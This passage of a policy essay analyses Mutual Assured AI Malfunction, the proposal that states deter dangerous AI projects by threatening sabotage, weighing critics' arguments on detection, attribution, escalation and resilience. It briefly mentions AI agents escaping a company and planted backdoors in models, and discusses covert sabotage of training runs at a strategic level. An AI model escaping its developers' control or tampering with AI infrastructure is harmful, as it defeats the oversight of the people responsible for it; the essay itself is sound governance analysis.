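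A hotline between governments is better suited to accidents than to sabotage. If a company's AI agents escape, its government has a reason to say so quickly, but a government that ordered an attack will deny it on a hotline as readily as in public. Asking is also risky for the victim, because it has to reveal that an attack succeeded, when it noticed and what evidence it has to a government that may be the attacker.

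The exchange that solved the Hugging Face case suggests a way to compare evidence while revealing less. Each side could hash the stolen credentials it had found and send only the hashes. Matching hashes would show that both were investigating the same attack, and neither side could work out the other's remaining credentials because such credentials are long and random. This would work only if both sides wanted to know the answer, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did on 20 July.

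## Whether the threat of sabotage deters

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, argues that governments could deter the most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

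### The proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start their argument from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that built it might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and get everyone killed, so rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case. They expect those rivals to escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally hostilities that reach beyond AI. They argue that a state that foresees this escalation should hold back from the start.

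The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAIM, however, the threat is to wreck a project before its owner can finish it, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

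MAIM is partly a forecast that states will behave this way whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine, and partly advice on making the standoff safer. It advises states to tell each other what would provoke them, accept inspections, build data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals panic. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the forecast and the advice are hard to tell apart. The difference matters because, if the forecast is wrong, a government that follows the advice may help create a standoff that would not otherwise exist.

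The threat of sabotage deters only if rivals can detect a dangerous project early, they can disable it, its owner knows they can, the damage lasts long enough to matter, and the exchange doesn't escalate into war.

### Seeing a dangerous project coming

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, explains why rivals may misjudge each other's progress. They can count chips and data centres from outside, but much progress comes from better algorithms, which they can't see. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. A breakthrough may also come faster than analysts can report it, and a dozen or more companies are hard to watch at once. Spying also creates a problem, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it too.

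Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and trigger unprovoked sabotage. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

Even with perfect surveillance, deterrence requires a red line, an agreed point at which a rival will act. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that gives only its author's views, David Abecassis objects that automation increases gradually, so no single step justifies an attack. A model built to write software will also be better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. A red line at full automation would leave little time to respond, while an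 earlier one would cover ordinary commercial products.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague red lines can still deter. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

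The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because both sides would recognise a national blackout when it happened, while a foreign government has to infer what a training run can produce. Rivals may also have refrained from attacking the grid for reasons other than deterrence.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand them. The MIRI essay calls this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with espionage and eventually supplement it with inspections. But espionage works only if security is poor. Barnett and Scher point out that a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to spy on it.

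### Disabling it

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that AI development is exposed to sabotage. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and several steps in the chip supply chain have few alternatives. Protecting all this would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on its models.

That argument supports open attacks and blocked supplies better than it supports quiet tampering. According to the MIRI essay, a developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint once it notices interference, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. To delay a year's work by six months through slower chips alone, a state would have to cut throughput by a third (12 / (1 − 1/3) = 18 months), which is too large a loss for engineers to blame on hot weather.

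Repeated sabotage might achieve more, but Barnett and Scher ask whether a state could sustain it. Each time the victim discovers a method, it learns to close a gap, so the state may run out of usable methods.

Open military attacks have limits as well. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an argument he made with two colleagues at RAND that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Destroying the five largest sites would remove only about 28 per cent of the power capacity that Epoch AI tracks.

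### Making the threat believable

A covert capability is hard to use as a threat. A state can display its missiles, but it can't demonstrate a hidden flaw in a rival's firmware without showing the rival where to look. The rival may suspect that the capability exists and still have no idea how much damage it could do.

Wildeford and Delaney add that the saboteur may be afraid to act. In a 2018 review of its nuclear policy, the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of a nuclear strike, and American leaders who expect this will treat the threat of sabotage as a bluff.

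Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and cyber commands prepare such attacks anyway, because it is their job. But preparing an attack shows that a government could carry it out, which doesn't settle the doubt about whether it would. The escalation ladder addresses that doubt better, because a government that follows a small attack with a larger one gives its rival a reason to believe it will carry out the next.

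### Why delay may not be enough

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that even a believable threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop. The state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the project survives.

A little algebra shows when this holds. Let G be what a state gains by winning the race, q the chance that sabotage stops it, C the extra cost of being stopped (wasted money, for instance), and R the value of a deal in which both sides hold back. Racing is the worse choice if

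q > (G − R) / (G + C)

The table sets G at 100. The other values are invented.

| Extra cost of being stopped (C) | Value of mutual restraint (R) | Sabotage deters if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% (never) |
| 25 | 0 | 80% |
| 0 | 40 | 60% |
| 25 | 40 | 48% |

The objection from Rehman and colleagues corresponds to the top row, where no sabotage is reliable enough to deter. A rival could still deter by making failure hurt more, which in practice means attacking things other than the AI project. The MIRI essay warns that this replaces a fairly stable kind of deterrence, which works by making an action fail, with a more dangerous kind that works by punishment. A rival could also make restraint more attractive. Delaney thinks this is feasible, because a China frightened enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI.

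(The formula assumes that leaders care only about averages. Cautious ones might stop at a lower risk, and ones who feared conquest might race at almost any.)

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They argue that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less provocative research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These effects are real, but having to spend on protection would only delay the state. Hendrycks and Khoja do think a state expecting such a strong response would hold back in practice, but that depends on sabotage being more reliable than the record suggests.

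### Keeping escalation within bounds

In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes how the threat of sabotage could cause the war it is meant to prevent. If each side believes the other will attack once it sees a breakthrough coming, the side close to a breakthrough has a reason to attack first. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if rivals threaten each other with sabotage, and only moderate if governments leave AI companies mostly alone.

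Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race. They argue that without red lines and talks, frightened states would attack anyway, with less warning. They have a point that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous under any doctrine. But Mazarr identifies a problem that MAIM adds by relying on states to strike first. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made a first strike pointless.

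Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, none of which gives one country sudden control. He thinks neither American nor Chinese officials currently behave as if one country were about to gain such control. If he is right, MAIM describes the present poorly, though it could still describe a later crisis.

In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put numbers on the forecast. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that America would back down:

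0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Lowering each guess by ten percentage points gives an estimate of 15 per cent, and raising each by ten gives 39. The estimate also covers missile and even nuclear strikes, so it is not the chance that covert sabotage would be enough. However, Delaney thinks cyberattacks and unattributed damage to data centres are more likely than anything more violent.

### Sabotage that nobody notices

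If a saboteur secretly slows a developer's chips by 5 per cent, a 90-day training run takes 4.7 days longer. If the developer's engineers blame the network, the saboteur gains that time but doesn't deter the developer. The developer has no reason to change its plans because it doesn't know that anyone objects to them.

Wildeford and Delaney list the difficulty of attributing sabotage as one of MAIM's weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who the saboteur is. Their reply has some merit, because a government that expects its training runs to fail has less reason to pay for them, even if it can't identify the saboteur.

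Hendrycks and Khoja also write, however, that early attacks can themselves "act as a message that a line has been crossed". An anonymous fault conveys that message poorly, because a developer that proves tampering learns that someone wants to slow it down, but not who, or which of its activities they want it to stop. It might respond by improving its security and carrying on. For covert attacks, then, the claim that sabotage can go unattributed partly conflicts with the claim that it can show a rival where the line is.

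A saboteur could get around this by admitting the sabotage to its rival in private. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in the Korean War, and US officials who knew kept quiet, partly to avoid public pressure for a wider war. A government could likewise tell its rival which training run it had damaged and why, while denying everything in public. The rival could then back down without humiliation, but it could also repair the flaw, and it would know whom to retaliate against.

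Delaney also mentions that China might claim to have planted backdoors in American models, whether or not it had. If American developers couldn't disprove the claim, their government might hesitate to use the models for military work. A bluff like this takes little effort, but it gets less convincing each time a model works as it should.

### When an accident looks like an attack

A state that has made its threat believable will also get the blame for faults it didn't cause.

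| What happened | Victim suspects sabotage | Victim suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | The threat may register, perhaps with the wrong state blamed | Delay without deterrence |
| Accident | Possible retaliation for something nobody did | An ordinary repair |

Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of faults caused by sabotage and 5 per cent of innocent faults. If sabotage causes only one in 1,000 unexplained faults, less than 2 per cent of the test's alarms are correct. If a rival's threat then leads a developer to raise its estimate of that share to one in ten, the developer will think an alarm has a 67 per cent chance of being correct (0.09 / 0.135), even if the rival has done nothing and every alarm is false.

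A more convincing threat of sabotage makes accidents more dangerous, because the victim is more likely to mistake them for sabotage. The accused government can't easily clear itself, since a guilty one would issue the same denial, and in models of imperfect attribution a victim can easily punish the wrong state. Talks about red lines would reduce the danger only if each side also believed the other's denials, which would be hard for states that have just threatened to sabotage each other.

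### Delay without deterrence

A state that sabotages a rival only to gain time can ignore most of these problems. It doesn't have to set a red line, prove its resolve or win a concession, because it isn't asking the rival to stop. It can start years before anyone builds superintelligence, and as long as the victim suspects nothing, the method keeps working and nobody demands retaliation.

The time gained by sabotage may be worth having if the state can use it to catch up. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack rival AI projects, because Russia can't otherwise compete. A country in that position gains little from an agreement that everyone should slow down, unless the agreement would slow its rivals more reliably than sabotage would.

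Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments in an imagined crisis, give some idea of how such campaigns might go. In *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, two exercises that Abecassis describes in the MIRI essay, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small, and players don't face the consequences that real officials would. Still, the outcome is plausible. If both sides lose 5 per cent of their speed, neither gains on the other, but each may fear that it would fall behind if it stopped its own sabotage.

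A sabotage campaign that has to stay hidden can't do much damage, and a state that later wants to deter its rivals will have to reveal the campaign. The state would then be admitting to every fault it had caused, and would probably be blamed for many others.

### Declared responses to attacks on AI

Some proposals from 2026 aim to deter the saboteur instead. In their July agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues report that experts ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important of the priorities they considered. Under this strategy, the United States would commit to specific consequences, such as sanctions or diplomatic penalties, for anyone who stole model weights or sabotaged AI infrastructure. It has made no clear commitment to protect privately owned AI systems, so an attacker may expect to go unpunished.

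The strategy would have a detailed, largely secret part to guide officials and a short public declaration that leaves the exact responses vague. Researchers outside government could work out which responses would be proportionate to theft, sabotage, supply-chain attacks or the coercion of staff, and which current law allows. Officials from several departments would then have to agree on a policy, and no office currently has that job.

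Gekker and colleagues say that the US government usually manages to identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. They want the strategy to specify how the government will act when the accused state disputes the finding. They also warn that a declaration could reveal to adversaries which assets are valuable and poorly defended.

The strategy is harder to apply to covert sabotage than to theft, because thieves have to move the weights out of the victim's systems, which gives the victim something to detect. Suppose that victims notice half of all sabotage, identify the right state in 60 per cent of those cases, and respond to 70 per cent of the attacks they attribute correctly. An attacker then faces a 21 per cent chance of punishment (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7), so the punishment must do nearly five times as much harm to the attacker as the attack did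 good before it deters. The strategy also requires a proportionate response, and one that severe may not be. Better detection would help more than harsher threats. If victims noticed 90 per cent of sabotage, the chance of punishment would rise to 38 per cent, and the harm needed to deter would fall to less than three times the attacker's gain.

A successful strategy of this kind would also undermine MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying open to attack. The United States can either try to make the AI in a given data centre safe from sabotage or accept mutual vulnerability there in exchange for restraint.

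Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also prepare to survive an attack, rather than stay vulnerable to one, and to retaliate if the other broke the promise. Either country could do so secretly, so the promise is only as reliable as each side's ability to detect tampering. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly prioritizes resilience, aiming to deter conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand disruption.

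Resilience is better suited to countering covert sabotage than a declared punishment is, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, or even to know there was one. A spare transformer shortens an outage by the same number of months whether a saboteur destroyed the old one or it wore out.
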